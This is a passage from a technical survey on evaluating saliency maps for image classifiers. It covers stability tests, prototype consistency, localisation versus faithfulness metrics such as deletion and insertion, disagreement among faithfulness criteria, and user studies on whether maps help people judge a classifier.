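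| Most patches added | Possible masks | Masks labelled "dog" | Stability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 15 | 11 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 0.75 |

The first row has five masks for four hidden patches because the definition counts the unchanged mask. Leaving it out would lower the rate from 4 in 5 to 3 in 4. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative definition that counts only additions of an exact size, which would give the lower rate. A mask that shows only the ears has a rate of 1 in every row because the blanket can't overturn a margin of 2.0.

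The unchanged mask matters much less in a real image. Jin and colleagues divided photographs into 196 patches and showed the classifier the top 49. There are 10,879 masks that add at most two of the other 147 patches, and 10,731 of these add exactly two. Larger additions produce far too many masks to check, so they draw a random sample and calculate the share that keep the label. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample needs

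$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

masks. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this is 150, regardless of the size of the image or the classifier. Unlike the 2023 guarantee, the method works on the original classifier.

If all 22 masks in a sample keep the label, we can conclude with 90% confidence that at most one mask in ten changes it. Jin and colleagues say this certifies the original, stricter kind of stability. But that definition allows no exceptions, and a sample of 22 masks could easily miss a single patch that changes the label.

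On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, LIME and SHAP gave more stable masks than gradient-based methods, and all the methods gave more stable masks than choosing patches at random. Masks that look alike can have very different stability rates. In one photograph of a loggerhead turtle, adding three patches to LIME's mask changed a vision transformer's label to "coral reef". Jin and colleagues also found that a mild version of the averaging, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often improved stability with little loss of accuracy.

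They acknowledge that the rate depends on how someone turns the map into a mask and how they hide the remaining patches. This matters for empty regions because the masks replace hidden patches with zeros, so uncovering the gap in a white letter C on a black background changes nothing. A map that is correctly brightest in the gap could produce a completely black image, and we couldn't tell from that image's label whether the classifier uses the gap.

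### Retraining the same network

Training starts from random weights and processes the photographs in random order. Two runs can produce classifiers with almost the same accuracy but different saliency maps. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks of each design on ten ImageNet classes and computed a map from each network for the same photographs. If $\mu$ is the average map and $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation at each pixel, the signal-to-noise ratio is

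$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}.$$

A ratio below 1 means that the maps vary more between networks than the size of what they have in common.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
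| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Grad-CAM at the last layer was clearly the most repeatable method. This may be partly because its grid is coarse. The photographs were 128 pixels wide, so a standard ResNet would end with a grid of 4 by 4 cells, which leaves little room for fine variation. SmoothGrad did poorly, although it was the most stable method in Agarwal and colleagues' tests. Adding noise to the image smooths out differences between nearby images but not between networks.

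The random starting weights were only part of the cause. When Woerl and colleagues gave every ResNet-18 the same starting weights, the ratio for pixel gradients rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. They also found that gradients tended to be noisier in deeper networks and less noisy in wider ones.

Even with Grad-CAM at the last layer, different networks sometimes highlighted noticeably different parts of a springer spaniel. Woerl and colleagues picked these examples by hand because the maps varied so much, so the examples don't show how often maps differ this much.

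A high ratio doesn't guarantee that the brightest region will recur, either. Suppose half the networks give the floor 0.50 and the head 0.49, while the other half give the floor 0.50 and the head 0.51. The ratio is about 71, far higher than anything in the table, yet the floor is brightest for half the networks and the head for the other half.

Saliency maps can also differ between retrained networks because of features that classes share, such as paws. In an earlier example, two classifiers gave identical probabilities, but the "dog" map peaked on the paws for one and on the ears for the other. If retraining produced each half the time, the signal-to-noise ratio would be only 1.6, although a map for the margin of "dog" over "cat" would be the same for both. Contrastive maps might therefore be more repeatable, but Woerl and colleagues didn't test them.

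Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps from many networks. The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 networks reduces it by a factor of about 5.5, and 50 by about 7. This helps a researcher who wants to know which features of the photographs go with each label, but it is less helpful for checking one particular classifier. If only 3 of the 30 networks learned to use the floor, the floor will look faint in the average, but those three networks still depend on it. Woerl and colleagues also warn that variation doesn't make the individual maps wrong.

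Summaries of many maps can be more repeatable than the maps themselves. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their contribution and calculates how strongly the rankings from different models agree. Most of these correlations changed little when the models were retrained with different random seeds. Williamson and colleagues found that saliency methods ranked by class sensitivity stayed in a consistent order across five retrained DenseNets. Neither result shows that the map for a single photograph would keep its brightest region after retraining.

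### Prototypes that keep matching the same body part

Each prototype in a network such as ProtoPNet should match one body part. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), Huang, Xue and colleagues test whether a prototype still matches the same part after a small change to the photograph.

They use bird photographs in which people have marked 15 kinds of body part. For each prototype, they find the peak of its similarity map, draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the peak, and list the marked parts inside. They then add random noise to the photograph and repeat the procedure. If $o_j(x)$ is the list for prototype $j$ and image $x$, and $\xi$ is the noise, the stability score is

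$$S_{\mathrm{sta}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}\mathbf 1\big[o_j(x)=o_j(x+\xi)\big].$$

Here $M$ is the number of prototypes, and $I_j$ is the set of test photographs from the prototype's own class. The last term is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 otherwise.

Huang and colleagues also calculate a consistency score, the share of prototypes whose box contains the same body part in at least 80% of the photographs from the prototype's class. The table gives their results for networks built on ResNet-34.

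| Network | Stability | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.6% | 10.0% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8% | 15.1% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 57.6% | 32.4% | 80.3% |
| TesNet | 65.4% | 53.3% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 72.1% | 70.6% | 84.0% |

In ProtoPNet, noise changed the list of parts in nearly half the cases. This doesn't always mean that the prototype jumped to another part of the bird. If the box contains the belly and a leg, moving it by a few pixels could leave the leg outside, which counts as a failure. A near tie can cause a real jump, because only the highest value determines the position of the box. The change from 0.49 to 0.51 barely affects the Lipschitz ratio, but it can count as a complete failure under this score.

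The formula can wrongly count a match to empty background as stable. If a prototype matches a patch of sky far from the bird, its list of parts is empty. If it still matches the sky after the noise is added, the list is empty again, so the two lists agree. The consistency score avoids this error because it requires an actual body part.

Neither score penalises a prototype for matching a part that other species share. A prototype that lands on the feet in every photograph can get full marks for both. In the original ProtoPNet, a match with one species' prototype counts against the other species, even those with almost identical wings. When Huang and colleagues removed this effect, their network's prototypes became both more stable and more generic. Stability rose from 66.3% to 69.9%, and the average number of similar prototypes from other classes rose from 3.9 to 8.5 per prototype.

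### Stable maps that are wrong

A bright strip caused by zero padding can appear in the map for every photograph. It can also remain after retraining, since the new network has the same padding. Small changes to the pixels may not reveal it, but flipping the photograph horizontally can. If the strip is always on the left, flipping the new map back puts the strip on the right, so it no longer matches the original map. This test would not reveal a frame of equal brightness on all four sides, because flipping leaves the frame unchanged.

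Flips are among the changes that Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE*, use to evaluate saliency methods. They compare maps with a structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. If an altered photograph keeps its label, its map should stay similar once any flip, shift or rotation has been undone. The average similarity in these cases is the method's consistency $c$. If the label changes, the map should change too, and sensitivity $s$ is the average of 1 minus the similarity. The sensitivity score also covers label changes between the final network and earlier stages of its training. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

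$$\mathrm{COSE}=\frac{2cs}{c+s}.$$

A method that gives every image the same map has perfect consistency but no sensitivity, so its COSE is zero. With a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3, the score is only 0.45.

Grad-CAM had the highest average consistency of the seven methods and the highest overall COSE, 64.7%. But on a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart, it scored only 44.0%, compared with 60.1% for integrated gradients. Daroya and colleagues think this is because CAM methods highlight large areas and so miss the small differences between species. A map that covers the whole bird would barely change when the label switched from one species to another. The network also matters, since Grad-CAM came first on the same birds with the transformer ViT-B/16, at 64.8%.

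Sensitivity, like the CASE overlap test, can penalize a method for correct maps. If a change in lighting makes the classifier switch from "dog" to "cat" and the maps before and after are both brightest on the paws, COSE lowers the method's score even if both maps are correct.

Stability under ordinary changes is no protection against deliberate ones, since tiny, carefully chosen alterations to an image can produce almost any saliency map.

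## Localisation and faithfulness as separate properties

Stability tests compare a map with other maps, so they can't show whether the brightest region is in the right place. That requires a comparison with something outside the map. Localisation is how well the map agrees with a region that a person has marked, such as an outline of the dog. Faithfulness is how well it matches the model's response when researchers change parts of the image. A map can have either property without the other, but papers often report good localisation as if it were evidence of faithfulness.

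### Scores based on a marked region

The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel. A map scores a hit if that pixel lies inside the marked region, and the result for a set of images is the share of hits.

Relevance mass accuracy uses the whole map. If $L_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$ and $R$ is the marked region, it is the share of the total saliency that falls inside the region:

$$\mathrm{RMA}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}L_i}{\sum_i L_i}.$$

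Overlap scores first turn the map into a region $B$, for example by keeping its brightest quarter. They then compare $B$ with $R$ by the same measure as for the prototype boxes earlier:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|B\cap R|}{|B\cup R|}.$$

The size of $B$ limits this score. If $B$ covers a quarter of the image and the dog covers a tenth, the best possible map scores 0.4.

The size of the marked region also affects the other two scores. A uniform map has a relevance mass equal to the region's share of the image, and a randomly chosen pixel hits the region with the same probability. A result of 30% is therefore poor for a dog that fills half the photograph but very good for a lesion that covers 1% of a scan.

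None of these formulas involves the model.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test from earlier sections removes the brightest parts of the image first. If $p_0,p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the target class's probabilities from the whole image to the last step, the score is the area under their curve:

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}.$$

A low deletion score is good. Insertion starts with everything removed and restores the brightest parts first, so a high score is good. A third measure, Iterative Removal of Features (IROF), divides the image into regions, ranks them by average saliency and removes them one by one. Higher IROF scores are better, the reverse of deletion. All three measures track only the target's probability, unlike the relative confidence drop used for contrastive maps.

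### A wrong map on the dog and a right map on the floor

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise dogs purely from pale floors, an extreme case of a learned background cue. Its "dog" probability is 0.9 when the floor is visible and 0.1 when a grey patch covers it, whatever the rest of the photograph contains. Two saliency methods explain the same prediction:

| | Head | Paws | Wall | Floor |
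|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map on the dog | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Map on the floor | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

Someone has marked the head and paws as the dog. The scores are:

| | Map on the dog | Map on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss |
| Relevance mass | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Overlap of the two brightest cells with the dog | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

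The map that highlights the dog does better on every localisation metric, although the classifier does not use the dog. Deletion and insertion correctly rank the map that highlights the floor higher. Anyone who chose a saliency method by its localisation would therefore choose the one that does not show the classifier's shortcut.

If the classifier did use the head and paws, all five scores would favour the map that highlights the dog. Localisation and faithfulness may therefore agree on most photographs in a collection but differ on those where a user most needs the map.

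### How the replacement affects the scores

Deletion and insertion, like occlusion, depend on what replaces the removed pixels. In the example, grey patches worked because they hid the floor and had no other effect. Pale patches would leave the classifier with a pale floor at every step, so the probability would never change. A black patch over the head might look so unlike the training images that it lowers the probability to, say, 0.3 even when the floor is visible.

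| Replacement | Deletion, map on the dog | Deletion, map on the floor | Insertion, map on the dog | Insertion, map on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Pale | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Black | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The scores don't distinguish the two maps when the patches are pale, and the wrong map scores nearly as well as the right one when the patches are black.

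In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tuned a saliency method for video classifiers and found that which version looked more faithful depended on how they removed patches. Lowering one setting from 2 to 1 improved the method's spatial score on a collection of action videos when they filled the patches with the clip's average colour (a standardised difference of +5.2), but worsened it when they left the patches out of the network's input sequence (−3.1).

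The scores also depend on the classifier. For example, suppose two classifiers use only two cells, the head and the paws, and a perfect map ranks those cells first. One classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if either cell is visible, and the other does so only if both are. The map gets a deletion score of 0.4 and an insertion score of 0.8 on the first classifier, and 0.2 and 0.6 on the second. The map is equally correct for both, so comparing these scores across networks is risky.

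### Brain tumours

That comparison matters for *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026), which used a public collection of 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients. Each slice shows one of three types of tumour, and radiologists had outlined every tumour.

Akter and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with the standard classification loss and another with an added term called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, or CGC. The term rewards maps that move with the image. If $T$ is a random crop and flip and $g(x)$ is the Grad-CAM map for image $x$, the map for the altered image, $g(T(x))$, should match the altered map, $T(g(x))$. For image $i$ in a training batch, the term is

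$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The denominator includes the maps of the other images in the batch, so the network can't do well by giving every image the same map. The radiologists' outlines played no part in training.

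The table gives averages over five rounds of training and testing. Each patient's slices were all in the same set, so the networks were never tested on patients from their training data.

| | Baseline | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
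| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localisation improved clearly for all three tumour types. Insertion also improved, but deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that the better localisation isn't evidence of a general gain in faithfulness.

Their figures support that conclusion, though insertion and deletion may conflict less than they appear to. Both scores rose by 0.05, which would happen if the second network simply gave higher probabilities to partly covered images. On that reading, faithfulness hardly changed overall, since the difference between insertion and deletion is 0.37 for both networks. Insertion changed more for some tumour types than it did on average, rising from 0.81 to 0.92 for gliomas and falling from 0.96 to 0.90 for meningiomas.

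Pituitary tumours are the most striking case. Both networks labelled more than 94% of these slices correctly, yet the brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in only 7.13% of them for the baseline and 12.67% with CGC. Relevance mass was 3.21% for the baseline and 5.11% with CGC. The coarse grid may be part of the reason, because each cell is 32 pixels wide and a small tumour may fill only one or two cells. Grad-CAM's averaging error is an unlikely cause, because a standard ResNet-50 pools its last feature maps.

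The network may also have recognised these slices by something other than the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wallis and Buvat, which found that tumour type in this collection can be predicted from the rest of the image. The cues come from the anatomy in view and from how someone chose a representative slice for each tumour. A slice that shows a pituitary tumour has to pass through the area around the pituitary gland, so the surrounding anatomy could identify the type. A map that misses the tumour could then accurately show what the network used. Akter and colleagues add that their own results don't establish whether the networks used such cues.

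The baseline's deletion score for pituitary tumours was 0.07 and its IROF was 0.91, both the best of the three tumour types, so removing the bright areas outside the tumour sharply lowered the predicted probability. But its insertion score was 0.43, the worst of the three. A network that gives "pituitary" a low probability whenever much of the slice is missing would produce all three scores, regardless of which parts were removed first. Removing the same areas in random order would show whether the map's ranking of them affected the scores.

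The study covers one collection, one type of network, one saliency method and one random seed. The differences between the five rounds show how results vary across patients, but not across retrainings on the same patients. The pointing game depends on a single pixel per map, so it could be especially sensitive to retraining. Akter and colleagues also didn't measure whether CGC made the maps more consistent under flips and crops, which is the purpose of the added term. They show only a few examples where it appears to have. They warn that some of the training crops, which kept as little as 8% of the image, may have cut out relevant anatomy.

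### A fixed spot in the centre

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map can localise well without depending on the image. As a control, Trędowicz and colleagues used a map that is always brightest in the centre of the frame, whatever the video, network or class. They compared it with four saliency methods, including their own (READ), on 300 short videos of people handling objects. Annotators had drawn boxes around the hands and objects.

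The last column of the table gives insertion minus deletion, measured on a larger set of videos from the same collection. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Pointing game | Overlap | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.101 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.19 | −0.031 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.281 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.205 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.451 |
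| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.364 |

The fixed spot beat Layer-CAM in the pointing game and tied with integrated gradients. It beat both on overlap and came within 0.03 of the best method, so overlap scores are almost no help in judging which maps are good. It did much worse than any real method on insertion minus deletion, but still beat the random map, presumably because the network uses the objects and they are usually near the centre.

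The random map placed 49% of its saliency inside the boxes, so the boxes must cover about half of the frame. Random maps also get a pointing score of 0.44, which makes a score of 0.66 less impressive than it sounds.

A centre control is hard to beat only when the marked regions cluster in the centre. Trędowicz and colleagues made a similar comparison across time in instructional videos with a marked step. The middle frame fell inside that step in only 7.3% of clips, against about 50% for a random frame.

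### Labels computed from a known region

Localisation does test correctness if the model can only have used the marked region. One way to arrange this is to choose a suitable label, without altering the images. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, using brain scans from about 45,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

They trained networks to predict measurements of single brain structures, such as the volume of the left caudate nucleus. A raw volume won't do as a label, because people with large brains have large caudates, and a network could estimate the volume from almost any part of the scan. Siegel and colleagues therefore collected many measurements of other structures and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns they share, $c_1,\dots,c_m$. They then subtracted from the raw measurement $v$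 whatever these patterns could predict:

$$u=v-\hat v(c_1,\dots,c_m).$$

The remainder $u$ was used as the label. The number of patterns ranged from 15 to 425 and was chosen by checking where in the brain the label still correlated with the scan.

To check the labels, they trained new networks on scans with the structure covered. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the label's variation that a network could predict.

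| Label | Whole brain | Structure covered |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the right pallidum | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Volume of the left caudate | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Volume of the left hippocampus | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Thickness of the left short insular gyrus | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Volume of the brain stem | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Except for the brain stem's label, the labels were almost impossible to predict without their structures. Siegel and colleagues then computed saliency maps and ranked the brain's regions by saliency. They counted a structure as detected if a method ranked it among the top three regions. Grad-CAM's detection rate was low, even for simple labels such as the thickness of the insular gyrus, and its maps were often diffuse or off target. SmoothGrad's detection rate was consistently high. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) often highlighted regions far from the structure.

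Siegel and colleagues argue that any saliency outside the structure must be the saliency method's error, but their check doesn't quite show this because of how they made the labels. Suppose a caudate's volume $v$ is the sum of overall brain size $g$ and a local part $u$, and the correction removes $g$. A network can predict $u$ by estimating $v$ from the caudate and $g$ from the rest of the brain, then subtracting. Covering the caudate leaves only $g$, which is unrelated to $u$, so $R^2$ drops to zero, as in the table. But this network still relies on the rest of the brain, just as the earlier classifier used the floor's brightness to cancel the lighting, so a map that highlights other regions could be right.

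The objection weakens the case against LRP more than the case against Grad-CAM. The network can't predict the label without the structure, whatever else it uses, so a method that leaves the structure out of its top three has probably missed something important. SmoothGrad found the structure in the same networks.

Siegel and colleagues think Grad-CAM and LRP failed on brain scans because their designers had natural photographs in mind. They report that both methods did well on ImageNet photographs and SmoothGrad did worse. But they compared the ImageNet maps with outlines of the objects, and a network may use more than the object. That comparison measures localisation, whereas the brain-scan test measures correctness, so the reversed ranking could partly reflect the change of test. A coarse final grid might also explain some of Grad-CAM's failures on small structures.

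### Randomising the weights

An older check is much less demanding. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) compares a trained network's map with one from the same network after its weights are replaced with random numbers. A map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned. Akter and colleagues note that some popular methods were insensitive to the change. The result was important because many people at the time judged maps by how sensible they looked.

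The test detects the fixed spot in the centre. In the version Trędowicz and colleagues ran, the spot's maps before and after randomisation had a correlation of 1.00, while the correlation for each of the four saliency methods was 0.06 or less.

The main criticism since then is that passing the test proves little, because a map of fresh random noise would also change completely. Integrated gradients had the lowest correlation of the four methods (0.01), but also the lowest insertion-minus-deletion score (0.205). MambaLRP had a slightly higher correlation (0.05) and more than twice the score.

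Failing the test isn't always conclusive either. Grad-CAM tends to highlight bright patches in an untrained network, as the theorem about the half-blind network showed. If the trained classifier does use the pale floor, the maps before and after randomisation may both be brightest there, and the map from the trained classifier would still be correct.

### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Deletion and insertion can rank two maps in opposite orders even when the replacement pixels don't distort the scores. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.6 if the head, the paws or both are visible, and adds 0.3 if the floor is visible, so the whole photograph scores 0.9. One map highlights only the head, and another highlights only the floor.

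| | Head | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Score when only this part is visible | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score when only this part is missing | 0.9 | 0.6 |

By itself, the head supports the label better than the floor does, so it scores higher on the test that researchers who work with text call sufficiency. The floor scores higher on their test of comprehensiveness, because the classifier needs the floor but can use the paws in place of the head.

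*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sets out eight such criteria in a common form. Each specifies which altered inputs to try, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. The criteria fall into three groups.

| What the explanation should do | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Predict how much the score changes | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
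| Name parts whose removal or disturbance changes the score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Name parts that keep the score high, or leave out parts that don't matter | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

Deletion works in much the same way as AOPC, which removes the highest-ranked features first. Infidelity is the most demanding, because it uses the map's actual values and not only their order. If $\phi$ is the list of attributions, $I$ is a random change to the input and $s$ is the model's score, it is the average of

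$$\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2.$$

Multiplying a map by ten would usually ruin its infidelity but leave its deletion score unchanged.

Shanklin and colleagues' rewritten versions of the eight criteria rank explanations exactly as the originals do. They conclude that the criteria measure different things, rather than measuring the same thing imperfectly. They trace the problem to the explanations themselves. A map that highlights the head leaves open whether the head is necessary for the label, sufficient for it, or worth a certain number of points. An explanation is faithful if its claim is accurate, so faithfulness can't be checked until someone decides what the claim is.

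Their main example comes from lending. US law requires a lender who turns down an applicant to give the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A standard method based on Shapley values splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either of the two unlisted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. The equal split shares responsibility fairly, but if the entry for credit use were an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

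The argument is persuasive for the criteria it covers, but Shanklin and colleagues admit only criteria that compare the model's scores on different inputs, so it's not surprising that all eight share the same basic standard. They exclude tests that retrain the model, and their restriction also rules out checks on the internal computation, such as the proof that HiResCAM shows the same products a network adds up. Someone who thinks an explanation should follow the computation could still say that all eight criteria measure the wrong thing.

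For the dog on the pale floor, the choice of test depends on what the reader wants to know. Replacing the floor with other floors and leaving the dog unchanged can show whether the label would stay the same in a different room. An insertion test can show whether a cropped picture of the dog is enough for the classifier. The same map may do well on one test and badly on the other.

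## What a misplaced bright region says about trust

Most people who look at the two maps of the dog want to know whether they can trust the classifier. They become suspicious when they see a bright patch of floor, and would be reassured by a bright face. Both reactions depend on several assumptions, some of them weak.

### "The bright region is off the dog, so the classifier is unreliable"

1. The map for "dog" is brightest on the floor.
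2. The classifier therefore relied on the pixels in that patch of floor.
3. A floor isn't proper evidence that an animal is a dog.
4. A classifier that relies on improper evidence will often mislabel new photographs.
5. This classifier is therefore unreliable.

Step 2 fails if the map misrepresents the classifier, for example when Grad-CAM's averaging brightens a cell that has no connection to the logit. It also fails if the cell over the floor holds information about the dog.

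Step 3 is false for the gap in the letter C and for a floor whose brightness cancels out the lighting. Whether step 4 holds depends on how much the floor affects the classifier's output and where people will use the classifier. A floor that adds 0.2 to a margin of 5 will rarely decide a label. Even strong reliance on pale floors may do no harm in a kennel where every floor is pale, but it would be a serious fault in an app for the general public.

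### "The bright region is on the dog, so the classifier is sound"

1. The map for "dog" is brightest on the dog's face.
2. The classifier therefore relied on the face.
3. It didn't rely on anything outside the dog that could change the label.
4. It used the face in a way that will also work for other dogs.
5. This classifier is therefore sound.

Step 2 can fail here too, since even a fixed bright spot in the centre of the frame will land on many dogs. Step 3 doesn't follow from the position of the brightest region, because a classifier can rely on both the dog's face and the floor.

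Step 4 can fail even if the map is perfectly accurate. Google PAIR's interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) includes a cat-and-dog classifier that relies on the animal's colour. Its maps highlight the face and body, as a reliable classifier's maps would. They show where the evidence is but not which property of those pixels the classifier uses, so a viewer could easily approve a classifier that will fail on a dog of an unusual colour.

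This second inference is probably more dangerous in practice, because someone who sees the brightest region on a face has a reason to stop investigating, whereas a bright region on the floor at least prompts them to look further.

### Trust in the map and trust in the classifier

When a saliency map is brightest on empty floor, the map may misrepresent a good classifier, or it may accurately show that the classifier relies on the floor when it shouldn't. How much this should lower someone's trust in the classifier depends on how often the map is wrong.

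Suppose 10 out of 100 classifiers rely on the floor and the other 90 rely on the dog. The map is brightest on the floor for 8 of the 10 and, by mistake, for 18 of the 90.

| | Relies on the floor | Relies on the dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map brightest on the floor | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Map brightest on the dog | 2 | 72 | 74 |

A bright floor on the saliency map raises the chance that the classifier relies on the floor from 10% to 31%, since 8 of the 26 maps with a bright floor are right and 18 are mistaken. That's a good reason to check, but the map is still more likely to be wrong than right. If only 2 maps were mistaken instead of 18, the chance would be 80%. Nobody knows these error rates for ordinary photographs.

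### What viewers learn from maps

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether saliency maps help people understand a classifier well enough to predict what it will do. In the study, 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a VGG16 network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs and the network's results for them. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples.

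People who saw the maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). Even the better result is poor, since someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, four times by mistake. Participants didn't know this, and they tended to overestimate the network, expecting it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in only 42.9%.

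The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network was sensitive to, and sorted the answers into features that a map could highlight, such as ears, and general properties, such as image quality. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9% of those mentioned by people who saw maps and 54.6% of those mentioned by people who didn't. For horses, people who saw maps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline much more often, while people who didn't were more likely to mention colour and background.

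Noticing the legs evidently didn't help people much in predicting the network's output. A saliency map doesn't show how far the score would fall without the legs, or whether another feature could replace them. It may also distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the output but aren't located in particular pixels.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether maps help people recognise a network's mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, covering four kinds of explanation. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes, without the class names, and tried to identify both the correct class and the one the network had chosen. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM.

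| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: accepted the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Birds: found the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds: found the network's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet: accepted the prediction | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet: found the correct class | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet: found the network's choice | 48.0% | 35.6% |

People accepted wrong bird predictions almost as often as right ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the study had no comparison group that saw no maps, so it's hard to say how much of the trust came from the maps.

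The results for mislabelled birds show the difference between the two kinds of trust, because the maps gave people some information about the network but none about whether it was right. More than half of the answers correctly identified the species the network had chosen, but only about a quarter identified the bird's actual species, which is no better than guessing.

Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and how well the map localised the object. Their participants weren't bird experts, who might have found the maps more useful. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. But that paper mainly concerns prototype networks, and choosing one class out of four doesn't require such ratings.

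*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of map by showing 166 graduates in information and communication technology one kind each. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with maps and estimated how accurate a ResNet-50 was on that class. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly.

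| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Share of saliency inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than LIME or guided backpropagation, and to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME. The differences are small, though, and how the maps were displayed may explain some of them. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint behind LIME's maps and missing behind those from guided backpropagation. The experiment also had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the three methods helped.

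Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic measures, including both in the table, but it didn't help people most. The groups didn't differ significantly in trust or satisfaction either. How much people like a map is therefore a poor guide to whether they understand the classifier.

### Cues that nobody suspected

People often recommend saliency maps for finding shortcuts. The hardest shortcuts to find are those the viewer has no reason to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately created such cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

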